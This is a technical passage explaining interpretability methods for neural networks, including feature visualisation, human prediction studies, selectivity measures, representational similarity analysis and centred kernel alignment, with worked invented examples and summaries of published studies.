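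Visualisations can mislead even when the score is high. Geirhos and colleagues describe a unit that responds to grass in a network whose training photographs always showed cows on grass. If its visualisation showed a realistic cow in a meadow, the image would pass the check but could lead someone to mistake the unit for a cow detector. They recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and running the check on every new visualisation method.

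One newer method, *Feature Accentuation* (2024), has gone through a version of the check. It starts the search from a photograph instead of noise. The search raises the unit's activation, with a penalty that grows as the image's activations in an earlier layer move away from those of the original photograph. The pictures exaggerate whatever in the photograph already activated the unit. In the layer-by-layer comparison, conventional visualisations again did poorly, but accentuated images correlated with photographs of the class even more closely than those photographs did with one another.

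The method comes close to optimising for that striking score, because the search begins at a photograph and the penalty keeps activations near those of a photograph. Without the penalty, the images drifted towards conventional visualisations. A very strong penalty gave excellent scores in early layers but worse ones in later layers. The method also introduced an error of its own when its developers accentuated the "school bus" unit in a photograph of an iguana. Features of a bus appeared in the picture, although the iguana did not activate that unit at all. To prevent this, they show the changes only in regions that contribute to the unit's activation.

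VITAL raises the same difficulty. Görgün and colleagues plotted images of five dog breeds by their activations in the second-to-last layer. VITAL's images landed in the middle of the clusters of real photographs, while images made by searching in frequency space all landed at one point far from the photographs. But VITAL copies the distribution of activations in real images, so its images should land near real ones. The plot also covers only one late layer, where even the older visualisations in Inception-V1 had begun to resemble photographs.

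Methods that make their images behave more like photographs therefore build in more information about photographs. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) makes the related criticism that hand-designed constraints may introduce biases from outside the network. It also criticises methods that search for a text prompt for an image generator, because a prompt loses information about the image, and this loss can make the result useless for units inside a network.

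### Can people predict what activates a unit?

An image might still help a person guess what else activates the unit, whatever route the image takes through the network. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on channels throughout Inception-V1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. On each trial, a participant saw reference images for one channel, some that activated it very strongly and some very weakly, along with two new photographs, one that activated it very strongly and one very weakly. The participant picked the new photograph they thought activated the channel strongly, rated their confidence, and then learned the right answer.

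The reference images were either synthetic, made with the method of Olah and colleagues, or photographs from ImageNet. The photographs were meant only as a baseline, but the ten participants in the first experiment did better with them, choosing correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent with synthetic images. Without reference images, they were close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. With synthetic images, they were also less confident than with photographs, and took an average of 3.7 seconds longer over their correct answers.

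A second experiment with 23 participants reproduced the result and varied the conditions. When participants had only one strongly activating image as a reference, accuracy fell to 65 per cent for synthetic images and 73 per cent for photographs. Publications often show just one visualisation per unit, so the lower figure is more relevant to their readers. Experience with convolutional networks did not significantly affect accuracy.

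Borowski and colleagues also examined whether published visualisations come from unusually clear units. Participants did slightly better on channels picked for their interpretability than on random ones, but the difference was not significant, and photographs remained more helpful than visualisations for both sets of channels. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

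These results are good evidence that synthetic images carry some information about a unit. They are consistent with the theorems, under which a person can be right about a particular unit, but no single way of reading the images is guaranteed to work for every unit. The experiment was easier than the easiest task in the theorems because the two photographs came from opposite ends of the range of activations. Borowski and colleagues made it easy on purpose, to find out how helpful the images could be at best. The functions x and x¹⁰ agree at both ends, so a test confined to the ends could not tell them apart.

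Photographs had an advantage here too, because the reference photographs and the test images came from the same collection. Participants could succeed by matching the general look of the pictures without working out what the unit responds to. This advantage is still a reason to prefer photographs if the goal is to predict a unit's responses to other photographs.

In 2021 Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues used more demanding experiments to test whether visualisations give people a causal understanding of a unit's activations. Geirhos and colleagues report that the study found no evidence that a widely used visualisation method does this better than simple alternatives. Photographs that strongly activate the unit again helped people predict its responses better than synthetic images did.

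*Feature Accentuation* includes a harder test, using photographs that activated a unit strongly but produced activations in its layer unlike those produced by the unit's most activating images. Participants saw one such photograph, with or without an explanation, and then chose which of two similar photographs activated the unit strongly. They were right 50.3 per cent of the time without an explanation, 55.9 per cent with the unit's most activating photographs, and 58.4 per cent with accentuated versions of the photograph they had seen. The paper reports a significant advantage for accentuation, but the difference between the two kinds of explanation is smaller than the standard error of each figure, which is about five percentage points.

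Neither explanation helped much, and this matters more for judging the value of preferred inputs. Participants shown the most activating photographs were right 92 per cent of the time when the test images were extremes, but only about 56 per cent of the time in this experiment. The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare the figures directly, but the drop is what we would expect if the top examples teach people about the top of a unit's range and not much about why a less typical image activates it.

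The main tasks in VITAL's user study, described earlier, were to rate how well an image fitted a word or a set of real image patches, and to describe an image in one's own words. These tasks test whether people recognise what is in the image, but not whether they can predict the unit's response to a new photograph. That requires knowing which of the things in the image affect the response.

Experiments with people are slow, and a network can have many thousands of units. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) have worked on measuring interpretability at scale without human participants. Geirhos and colleagues tried a measure based on their theory that simpler functions should be easier to understand from a visualisation. They used 84 Inception-V1 units for which an earlier experiment had recorded how well people could tell strongly activating images from weakly activating ones. For each unit,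 they started a search from each of 20 highly activating photographs and measured the angle between successive gradients. If the activation is a linear function of the input near the photograph, the gradient keeps the same direction and the angle is zero.

Units with smaller angles at the start of the search were easier for people to interpret, but the rank correlation of −0.36 leaves most of the variation between units unexplained. The correlation weakened when the measure included later steps. A second measure, how far the whole search strayed from a straight line, had almost no relation to people's performance (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues therefore treat the finding as preliminary, and the correlation is too weak for the angle measure to replace human participants.

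### Units with several preferred inputs

The functions x and x¹⁰ each have a single peak, but a unit's activation can have many, and these may correspond to quite different things. Nguyen and colleagues mention a unit in CaffeNet, apparently a face detector, that responds to both human and lion faces. Other units respond to several things that seem unrelated, perhaps because a network spreads its features over many units.

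The pattern that activates a unit most strongly need not be the most important one. Suppose, in an invented example, that a unit's activation is 10 for a rare pattern, which appears in 10 out of 1,000 photographs, and 7 for a common pattern, which appears in 200 others. All remaining photographs produce activations below 5. Activation maximisation would return the rare pattern, and the nine most activating photographs would all contain it. Yet about 95 per cent of the 210 photographs that push the activation above 5 would contain the common pattern. If the next layer responds to any activation above 5, most of its responses would be to the common pattern, which the visualisation does not show.

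Nguyen and colleagues list several ways to make the search find more than one peak, besides the different starting images and the diversity term described earlier. These include blocking some connections at random during backpropagation and maximising two units at once. For example, maximising a "bird" unit together with an "apron" unit, and then with a "candles" unit, produces two distinct images of birds. They judge that such methods have had limited success, partly because someone has to decide how different two images should be, and by what measure. A diversity term that is too weak produces images that show the same thing, while one that is too strong may force differences unrelated to what the unit responds to.

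Starting from photographs partly avoids that decision. *Feature Accentuation* applies its method to channels inside a network, and different starting photographs bring out different things that the same channel responds to. But the researcher must then choose the photographs, and will miss any response that none of them provokes.

### Selectivity over the whole range

A preferred input cannot establish that a unit is a detector of what the image shows, though a clear, recognisable image tempts people to describe it as one. A detector must respond reliably to its object and not respond to anything else, and the input that produces the peak response shows neither. The usual test is to set an activation threshold and count the images that exceed it. Precision is the proportion of those images that show the object. The hit rate is the proportion of all images of the object that exceed the threshold,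 and the false-alarm rate is the proportion of all other images that do.

These measures can give very different impressions of the same unit. Take an invented unit whose feature visualisation looks like a lighthouse, and pass 10,000 photographs through the network, 100 of which show lighthouses:

| Threshold | Lighthouses above it | Other photographs above it | Precision | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
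|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 100% | 9% | 0% |
| 5 | 30 | 120 | 20% | 30% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 90 | 2,970 | 2.9% | 90% | 30% |

No threshold in the table makes the unit a good lighthouse detector. The nine photographs that activate it most all show lighthouses, so its precision looks perfect to someone who sees only those. But a threshold that admits only those nine misses 91 of the 100 lighthouses, and one low enough to catch most of the lighthouses also admits nearly a third of all other photographs.

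Averages can also make a unit seem more selective than it is. If its mean activation is 4 for lighthouses and 0.8 for other photographs, the difference divided by the sum is 3.2 / 4.8, or about 0.67. On this index, 0 means the averages are equal and 1 means the unit responds only to lighthouses, so 0.67 suggests a fairly selective unit. But the index does not reflect how much the two sets of activations overlap or how rare lighthouses are.

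Gale and colleagues (2020) studied supposed "object detectors" inside convolutional networks and found that a unit's best inputs can suggest much more selectivity than its full range of responses shows. A unit with poor hit and false-alarm rates may still carry useful information when the network combines it with others, so their finding counts against the label "detector" more than against the unit's usefulness. Selective units may even be less useful. Borowski and colleagues cite work by Morcos and co-authors suggesting that units with easily understood preferences matter less to a network than other units.

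Researchers can address this problem by looking at natural examples from the whole range of activations, as Olah and colleagues did for the unit that responded to dog fur. They can divide the range into bands and draw photographs at random from each. For the invented unit, every photograph with an activation above 9 would show a lighthouse, but only about one in seven (21 out of 141) would between 5 and 9, and about one in fifty between 1 and 5. If the others were mostly church towers, chimneys and white columns, a better hypothesis would be that the unit responds to tall, pale shapes, and that lighthouses are just the best examples in the collection. To test this, the researchers could collect new photographs of pale towers and of short, dark lighthouses, and predict the activations before measuring them.

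## How does representational similarity analysis compare a layer with the world?

Sampling photographs from across a unit's whole range of activations shows what the unit responds to. But a layer can have thousands of units, and a property such as shape may affect many of them slightly without being what any one of them mainly responds to. RSA uses all the units of a layer at once. If a layer represents shape, inputs with similar shapes should be closer together in its activation space than inputs with different shapes.

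The idea is older than deep networks. In 1970 the psychologists Shepard and Chipman published a study of how people represent the shapes of American states, in which they described a relationship they called "second-order isomorphism". If Colorado looks more like Wyoming than like Florida, a person's internal states for Colorado and Wyoming should also be more alike than those for Colorado and Florida, though none of them has to be shaped like the state it represents. Kriegeskorte (2009), in *Relating population-code representations between man, monkey, and computational models*, traces RSA to this work and points to Edelman's 1998 introduction to it.

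Edelman and colleagues also applied the idea to brain scans in 1998. They showed people computer-drawn animals and vehicles, and according to Kriegeskorte and Kievit, both the scans and people's similarity judgements reflected the division between categories. In 2000 Laakso and Cottrell applied it to artificial networks, correlating the dissimilarities among the activity patterns of their hidden units (the units between input and output). Many early researchers used such analyses to explore their data. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini named the method in 2008 and proposed it as a general way to test hypotheses and computational models.

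### From inputs to distances

The researcher first chooses the inputs, often a few dozen images. N inputs form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 54 images give 1,431 pairwise distances. Kriegeskorte recommends using many different inputs and treating each separately, instead of averaging over predefined groups.

Researchers next pass each input through the network and record the layer's activations as one list of numbers. For a convolutional layer, they often flatten the grids of all the channels into this list. A layer with 256 channels, each a 13 by 13 grid, gives a list of 43,264 entries. Every position in a grid then counts as a separate unit, so moving an object across the image changes the list even if each channel's average stays the same.

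*THINGSvision* (Muttenthaler and Hebart, 2021) describes software that automates this step. The software saves the image names in the order it processed them, because operating systems sort files differently and a mistake would attach activations to the wrong images. It can also load a network with random weights, so researchers can check how much of a result comes from the architecture rather than from training.

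To turn two lists of activations, x and y, into a distance, researchers commonly use one of these formulas:

- The Euclidean distance is √Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)², the ordinary straight-line distance between the two points.
- The cosine distance is 1 − Σxᵢyᵢ / (√Σxᵢ² √Σyᵢ²), which depends only on the angle between the two points as seen from zero.
- The correlation distance is 1 − r, where r is the Pearson correlation between the two lists. It equals the cosine distance after subtracting each list's own average from its entries.

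They can disagree completely about which inputs are alike, as an invented layer with three units shows:

| Activations for the two inputs | Euclidean | Cosine | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) | 3.74 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) | 17.32 | 0.05 | 0 |
| (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1) | 2.83 | 0.29 | 2 |

Correlation distance ignores the overall level of activation and its spread, so it is zero for the first two pairs. Cosine distance ignores doubling every activation but not adding 10 to each. Euclidean distance is sensitive to both changes, so a few units with large activations can dominate it. The last pair is the closest of the three by Euclidean distance and the furthest apart by correlation distance. The right measure depends on whether the overall level matters for the question. For example, a layer might encode an image's contrast in the level of activation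 and the object in the pattern, and correlation distance would then discard the contrast.

The distances for all pairs of inputs form the layer's dissimilarity matrix, which has one row and one column per input and zeros on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself. The matrix is symmetric, so the comparison uses only the half below the diagonal.

### Turning a property into distances

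The researcher then makes a model matrix for each candidate property, using the same inputs in the same order. For a category, the simplest matrix has a 0 for every pair from the same category and a 1 for every other pair. For a measurable quantity such as size, each entry can be the difference in that quantity between two inputs. People can also supply the entries by judging how similar the inputs are.

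The rows and columns of both matrices now stand for inputs, so RSA can compare the matrices without matching units, just as it does when comparing a model with a brain. Shape has no units to match with the layer's, but we can measure how much any two images differ in shape. The order of the layer's units doesn't matter either, because each distance is a sum over all of them.

Rotating the whole activation space also leaves Euclidean and cosine distances unchanged. It generally changes correlation distances, because it changes the average that is subtracted from each list. For example, we could replace units A and B of the made-up layer with units whose activations are 0.6A + 0.8B and 0.6B − 0.8A. Each new unit responds to a mixture of shape and colour, but the Euclidean distance between any two inputs stays the same. An RSA result therefore describes the layer as a whole and doesn't show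 which units carry the property.

### The made-up layer

In the made-up layer, where unit A follows shape and unit B follows colour, the red square is at (1, 3) and the blue circle at (0, 0). Their squared Euclidean distance is 1² + 3² = 10. The other pairs follow in the same way:

| Pair | Squared distance | Colour matrix | Shape matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square, blue square | 9 | 1 | 0 |
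| Red square, red circle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red square, blue circle | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue square, red circle | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue square, blue circle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 9 | 1 | 0 |

Correlation distance would not work here. With only two units, the correlation is always 1 or −1, except for the blue circle, where it is undefined because the two activations are equal. The red square and the red circle would also be at a distance of 0, so the difference in shape would be lost.

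The Pearson correlation between the squared distances and the colour matrix is about 0.99, and with the shape matrix it is about −0.41. Unit A follows shape perfectly, but someone who saw only these two figures would conclude that the layer tracks colour and doesn't track shape, or even somehow reverses it.

The negative figure comes from the choice of inputs. Two distinct inputs that share a shape must differ in colour, so their squared distance is always 9, whereas the average squared distance between inputs with different shapes is 5.5. The same constraint gives the two model matrices a correlation of −0.5. A larger set of inputs weakens this correlation. With k colours, k shapes and one input for each combination, it is −1/k, so ten colours and ten shapes would give −0.1.

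Regression on both model matrices together takes this overlap into account. It looks for the weights that best reproduce the distances as a sum:

squared distance = constant + b₁ × colour + b₂ × shape

Here the fit is exact, with a constant of 0, a weight of 9 for colour and a weight of 1 for shape. A squared Euclidean distance is the sum of the units' contributions. Unit B contributes 3² = 9 whenever the colours differ, and unit A contributes 1 whenever the shapes differ. Without squaring, the constant would be 0.84 and the weights would be 2.16 for colour and 0.16 for shape, which are harder to relate to the units.

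A related remedy is the partial correlation, which is the correlation between two quantities after removing the part of each that a third predicts. The partial correlation between the distances and shape, with colour removed, is exactly 1 because shape accounts for all the variation in the distances that colour doesn't, but it doesn't show how small that remaining variation is.

### What the comparisons ignore

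Pearson correlation ignores the average size of the distances and their scale, but it assumes that they rise linearly with the entries of the model matrix. Spearman's rank correlation drops this assumption and uses only the order of the distances, so it ignores how much they differ. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend rank correlations for brain data because nobody knows how brain scans distort the distances between the underlying patterns. Regression uses the sizes of the distances, but it accounts only for properties that combine by adding.

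For the made-up layer, Spearman's correlation is 0.87 with colour and 0 with shape. Shape now appears irrelevant instead of reversed, even though the layer and the distances are the same as before.

Category matrices consist mostly of ties, which causes a further problem for rank correlations. Nili and colleagues simulated data for which they knew the true matrix, which predicted differences within categories as well as between them. Spearman's correlation ranked two simple category matrices significantly above the true one, whereas Kendall's τ_A ranked the true matrix highest. τ_A is the number of pairs of entries that the two matrices order alike, minus the number they order oppositely, divided by the total number of pairs. A matrix with many tied entries therefore cannot get a high score. In the made-up layer, even the colour matrix reaches only 8/15, or 0.53.

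A common method uses correlation distance to compare responses within the layer and Spearman's correlation to compare the resulting matrices. *Teaching CORnet human fMRI representations for enhanced model-brain alignment* applies it layer by layer to compare networks with brain scans. The images are 50 photographs, 40 artificial shapes and 10 letters, and the letters give only 45 pairwise distances.

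### Centred kernel alignment

Researchers in machine learning more often use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for neural networks in 2019. To compute linear CKA, one fills a table with the dot products Σxᵢyᵢ, instead of distances, for every pair of inputs, including each input with itself. One then centres the table by subtracting the row and column averages from each entry and adding the average of the whole table. The score is the cosine similarity of two such tables, treated as vectors. This is the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their lengths.

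*An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) shows that linear CKA gives the same score as RSA with squared Euclidean distances, centring and cosine similarity. Let K_ij be the dot product of the activations for inputs i and j. The squared Euclidean distance between those activations is K_ii + K_jj − 2K_ij. K_ii is constant along each row and K_jj along each column, so centring removes both and leaves −2 times the centred table of dot products. Linear CKA compares these centred tables by cosine similarity, which the factor of −2 does not affect. Williams suggests that many people regard the methods as distinct because different communities use them and seldom cite each other.

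Centring changes the result for the made-up layer:

| Comparison with the layer | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.99 | −0.41 |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.87 | 0 |
| Kendall's τ_A | 0.53 | 0 |
| Regression weight | 9 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.99 | 0.11 |

Linear CKA gives shape a small positive score because it uses the whole table, including the diagonal. Diagonal entries pair each input with itself, which adds the case missing from the other pairs, where colour and shape are both the same. After centring, the colour and shape tables have a similarity of 0, so the layer's scores are the regression weights rescaled, 9/√82 for colour and 1/√82 for shape.

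Williams gives a similar example of what can go wrong without centring. For three inputs and two units, the cosine similarity of two uncentred distance matrices cannot fall below 1/3, however different the two systems are. He does not recommend centring in every case and calls for more research on whether it is desirable.

The choice of similarity measure can matter less with large sets of real data. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) used RSA to map how closely regions of the brain match artificial networks, then repeated the analysis with other measures. The strength of the match across regions correlated at 0.99 between Pearson and Spearman RSA, and at 0.91 between Pearson RSA and CKA. But CKA gave higher scores to a region that handles objects and lower ones to early visual areas, so a claim about which region matches best could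 still depend on the measure.

In every comparison in the table, colour affects the distances in the made-up layer more than shape does. But the network's output depends only on unit A, so it varies with shape but not with colour. Colour scores higher because unit B has a wider range of activations.

### Shuffled labels and the noise ceiling

Two matrices can correlate by chance. To estimate how easily this happens, researchers shuffle the input labels in one matrix, which moves whole rows and columns together, and recompute the correlation. They repeat this, usually a thousand times or more, and count how often the shuffled correlation is at least as high as the real one. Shuffling the distances individually would be a mistake because distances that share an input are not independent, and one odd photograph, for example, makes a whole row of distances large.

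The made-up layer fails this test despite its correlation of 0.99. Four labels have only 24 orders, and eight of them leave the colour matrix unchanged, so a third of shuffles give the same correlation as the real labels. Nili and colleagues set the minimum at seven inputs, because six have only 720 orders, but their software requires at least 20.

A model matrix can pass the significance test easily. In a simulation by Nili and colleagues with 12 participants, all but one of the candidate matrices were significantly related to the data, including several with very small correlations. They argue that progress comes from comparing many candidates and knowing the highest correlation the data allow.

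The noise ceiling estimates the highest correlation a candidate dissimilarity matrix could reach given the noise in the data. When several people's matrices differ, no single matrix can correlate perfectly with all of them. The one that comes closest is essentially their average, and its average correlation with the individual matrices gives an upper bound. This bound slightly overestimates how well the true matrix would do, because the average includes each person's own noise. Correlating each person's matrix with the average of the others gives a lower bound. If a candidate falls below the range between these bounds, a better candidate should exist. If it reaches the range but the range is low, the data are too noisy to show what the candidate still gets wrong.

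A network with fixed weights gives the same activations every time it receives the same image, so the layer's matrix has no measurement noise. The noise ceiling matters when the model matrix comes from people's judgements. A researcher could also train the same network several times from different random starting weights and treat each copy as a participant, to find out which distances depend on the starting weights.

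### Shape and category in four networks

In photographs, category and shape usually go together. Animals have legs and rounded outlines, and tools are often long and thin, so a layer that separates animals from tools may only be responding to outlines. Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues (2020), in *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, used two sets of greyscale images in which shape does not predict category.

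Set A has 32 images, divided equally among bar-like animals (such as a slug), other bar-like things (a wooden spoon), blob-like animals (a guinea pig) and other blob-like things (a squash). Set B has 54 images, one for each combination of six categories (minerals, animals, fruit and vegetables, musical instruments, sports equipment and tools) and nine types of shape.

As a check, they trained a simple classifier on a coarse description of the edges in each image. It identified the shape correctly for 87.5 per cent of the images in Set A and 69 per cent in Set B. It identified the category correctly for only 37.5 per cent in Set A and 10 per cent in Set B, which is worse than guessing.

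People produced the model matrices by arranging the images so that similar ones lay close together, once by meaning and once by perceived shape. Four people did this for Set A and sixteen for Set B. The shape and category matrices were almost uncorrelated in Set B (0.006), but in Set A they correlated at 0.48, even though the design had separated the two properties. Without a correction, a layer that tracked only shape would have appeared to track category as well. Zeman and colleagues therefore used partial correlations for Set A.

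They passed the images through four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, with between 8 and 50 layers. For every layer, they computed correlation distances and compared them with the model matrices using Spearman's correlation. They set the significance threshold by shuffling the labels a thousand times.

In the first layer, shape was above the threshold in most cases, with correlations from 0.12 to 0.24 for Set A and from 0.24 to 0.36 for Set B. Category was not. It stayed at or below the threshold through most of each network, rose in the last few layers, and peaked in the final one, just before the step that turns scores into probabilities. These are the correlations in that layer:

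| Network | Set A, shape | Set A, category | Set B, shape | Set B, category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| VGG-19 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| ResNet50 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

Zeman and colleagues conclude that the networks represent category independently of shape. The rise in correlation with category in the last layers supports this, since it appeared in four architectures and with two sets of images. The rise is less surprising in a layer whose units each stand for one of ImageNet's classes. ResNet50's correlation with category for Set A, 0.22, is also well below the range of 0.34 to 0.42 given in the paper's text.

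Even in the final layer of CaffeNet, shape had a higher correlation than category for both sets, and in ResNet50 it was more than twice as high for Set A. Zeman and colleagues suggest that this is because people judged shape in a fairly abstract way. Whether an object is more like a bar or a blob stays the same when it moves or turns, so this property could persist through to the final layer. Shape in Set B depends more on the outline that an object casts on the retina, and its correlations rose in the middle layers and then fell roughly to where they had started.

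A correlation of 0.37 accounts for about 14 per cent of the variation in the ranks of the distances, so most of the geometry of these layers reflects something other than the property in question. The correlations for category cannot be compared across the two sets, because Set A has two categories and Set B has six, and Zeman and colleagues note that fewer groups tend to produce higher correlations. The matrices for Set A are based on the judgements of only four people, and noise in those judgements may have lowered the correlations for that set by an unknown amount.

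### Animals and their surroundings

A model matrix can also describe a fact that no single image shows. Bracci, Mraz and colleagues (2023), in *The representational hierarchy in human and artificial visual systems*, used 48 pictures, four of each of six animals and four of each animal's usual habitat. The pairs included polar bears and ice, gorillas and jungle, and clownfish and anemones. The animals appeared on neutral backgrounds, so a picture of a polar bear contained no ice.

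Bracci and colleagues used one model matrix that separated animals from scenes and another that put each animal close to its own surroundings and far from everything else. The two matrices had a correlation of only −0.05, so a layer could match either one without matching the other. Further matrices covered simple visual features and the similarity among pictures of the same thing. The researchers computed correlation distances, and in the brain-scan part of the study they checked that two other distance measures gave the same results.

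In four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet to recognise objects, the middle and later layers separated animals from scenes. Late layers also represented animals as similar to their usual surroundings, in close agreement with people's judgements of what belongs together. How well a network grouped animals with their surroundings depended on how often the two had appeared together in its training images.

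That dependence affects how the result should be described. ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, so a network can use ice as well as white fur to arrive at "polar bear", and does not have to separate the animal from its background. Two pictures that favour the same label may end up close together for that reason alone. The short distance between the bear and the ice is therefore equally compatible with the layer representing where polar bears live and with it representing which label a picture favours.

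## What can make the distances in a layer misleading?

Distances are open to more than one description, and they can also exaggerate one property and hide another, as they did in the made-up layer. Trained networks show similar imbalances.

### Unequal shares of the variance

A layer's variance is the average squared distance of its points from their common centre. In the made-up layer, colour contributes 2.25 to the variance and shape 0.25, so colour accounts for 90 per cent of it. Colour and shape contribute to the squared distances between inputs in the same nine-to-one ratio. A property with a larger share of the variance therefore has more influence on the dissimilarity matrix.

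Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested whether a network that computes two properties equally well gives them equal shares of its representation. They trained a small network on lists of 32 zeros and ones to output two properties of each list separately. The easy property was the value of one particular entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd or even. The remaining 27 entries were irrelevant. After training, the network computed both properties correctly for lists it had not been trained on.

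The researchers then calculated how much of the variance in the last layer before the output each property explained. In a follow-up, *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that the easy property explained over 50 per cent and the hard one around 5 per cent. The output units read both properties from this layer by adding up weighted activations, so the gap does not come from a difference in how the network uses them.

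With shares like these, RSA barely detects the hard property. Suppose the shares are exactly 50 and 5 per cent, the two properties are independent, each divides the inputs in half, and the rest of the variance is unrelated to either. A difference in the easy property then adds ten times as much to the squared distance between two inputs as a difference in the hard one. Over many random inputs, the Pearson correlation between the squared distances and a model matrix for the hard property cannot exceed about 0.10, even though the layer distinguishes odd sums from even ones perfectly.

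The same imbalance appeared when the researchers used RSA to compare networks. A network trained on both properties looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard property did not look particularly similar to one another. These comparisons used Euclidean distance, but cosine distance gave much the same results.

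The order of learning partly explains this. The network learned the easy property almost at once, and that property's share of the variance kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was getting better at the hard one. To separate the effects of difficulty and order, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard property first. This narrowed the gap between the properties' shares, but the easy property still had the larger share.

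Hard properties also lose variance because a network can compute them in several ways. For example, a network might have to report whether exactly one of two entries, X and Y, is 1. One unit could respond if at least one entry is 1 and another if both are, and the output could subtract the second from the first. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) would then produce identical activations. The network could also get the right answer with one unit that responds to "X but not Y" and another that responds to "Y but not X", which would put the same two inputs far apart.

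To allow for this, the researchers repeated their regression with a separate label for every possible pattern of the relevant entries (sixteen patterns if four entries matter). These labels can capture any function of those entries. With them included, the gap disappeared, and in some cases slightly reversed, for networks that had learned the hard property first. A large gap remained for networks that had learned both properties together.

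How common a property is also matters. Properties present in 10 per cent of the inputs had smaller shares than equally difficult ones present in 50 per cent. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that networks learn common properties earlier because more training examples contain them. But some of the difference may come from how variance is calculated. A property coded as 0 or 1 has a variance of 0.25 if half the inputs have it and 0.09 if a tenth do, so the rarer one would get a smaller share even if the layer separated inputs with and without each property by the same distance.

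A researcher cannot correct for these effects by assuming that easy properties always look too important. In an experiment with synthetic images of single objects, ordinary convolutional networks gave colour the largest share. ResNets, which have extra connections that skip layers, favoured shape, even though they too learned colour first and shape last. When the images contained three objects and the task changed, ResNets favoured colour and texture. The networks were small and the tasks artificial, so the size of the imbalance could be quite different in a large classifier.

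A network can make substantial use of a property that explains only a small share of the variance. In one of the small networks, Lampinen and colleagues used their regression to predict the activations with and without a property, then added or subtracted multiples of the difference. This could reverse the network's answer about that property for every input without affecting its answer about the other property. The hard property needed a smaller change than the easy one because inputs that differed in the hard property were already closer together.

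The imbalance also complicates the earlier suggestion of training several copies of a network and treating them as participants. If each copy computes a hard property in a different way, the distances will differ between copies, and those differences will count as noise in the noise ceiling. In the 2025 paper, networks trained on several hard properties matched one another less well than they matched networks trained on several easy ones. A model could therefore reach the noise ceiling without computing any of the hard properties.

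### Similarity carried over from the inputs

Two photographs with similar pixels tend to produce similar activations in a network's first layers, whatever its weights. An early layer could therefore match a model matrix for shape only because objects of similar shape cover similar pixels. This may be why the first layers in the study by Zeman and colleagues already matched people's judgements of shape.

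Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, showed how strong the effect can be. They made two random networks by adding different random noise to every weight of a trained ResNet-18, then compared their first layers on 20 small photographs. Linear CKA was 0.99 between the random networks but only 0.95 between the trained network and a version trained further on photographs of this kind, although the second pair should have had more in common.

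Their correction removes whatever the distances between the raw inputs can predict. Write D for the squared distances in a layer and D⁰ for the squared distances between the inputs' pixels. The corrected distances are

D − αD⁰, where α = Σ(D × D⁰) / Σ(D⁰)²

and the sums run over all pairs of inputs. This α makes the remainders as small as possible overall. One then compares the remainders from two layers instead of the original distances. For CKA, the same procedure uses tables of dot products, with an extra step that removes negative eigenvalues so that the corrected table is still valid for CKA.

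In an invented example with three inputs, α is 31/14 (about 2.21) for network P and 39/14 (about 2.79) for network Q.

| Pair of inputs | Pixels | Network P | Network Q | P corrected | Q corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −0.21 | 0.21 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | −0.43 | 0.43 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 0.36 | −0.36 |

Before the correction, both networks rank the three pairs in the same order, so Spearman's correlation is 1, but afterwards it is −1. All the agreement came from the pixel distances, and the two networks depart from those distances in opposite directions.

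In the comparison of first layers, the correction lowered CKA to 0.43 for the random networks and to 0.72 for the trained ones, which puts them in the expected order. Cui and colleagues also compared a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet with 50 trained on a smaller collection, CIFAR-10. They counted how many of these pairs were significantly more similar than pairs of random networks made by adding noise. In the first of the network's eight blocks of layers, RSA identified 18 per cent of the trained pairs before the correction and all of them afterwards. In the second block, it identified none before and all afterwards. From the third block on, it identified none with or without the correction. Corrected CKA worked up to the fourth block.

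Part of the failure in deep layers may reflect a real difference between the networks, because the two collections contain different classes. But the method also assumes that input similarity adds to whatever else determines the distances, which Cui and colleagues acknowledge may not hold in deeper layers. Subtracting the distances in the previous layer instead of those in the input worked better for deep blocks, but it discards everything that earlier layers contributed.

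The benefit also depended on the task. In one experiment, researchers further trained copies of a language model on text in English, Spanish, Polish or Russian, and tested whether copies trained on languages less like English had moved further from the original model. The rank correlation between model similarity and language similarity rose from −0.36 with ordinary CKA to 0.92 with the corrected version. But when they used CKA to predict which image classifiers would have similar accuracy on corrupted photographs, the correction raised the average correlation only from 0.139 to 0.145.

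When comparing a single layer with a model matrix, one can make a similar correction by adding the pixel distances to the regression as a competing predictor. The result then measures what the layer adds to its input, which may be much less than what it represents. For example, if later layers use a similarity of shape that was already present in the pixels, the regression will attribute it to the pixels.

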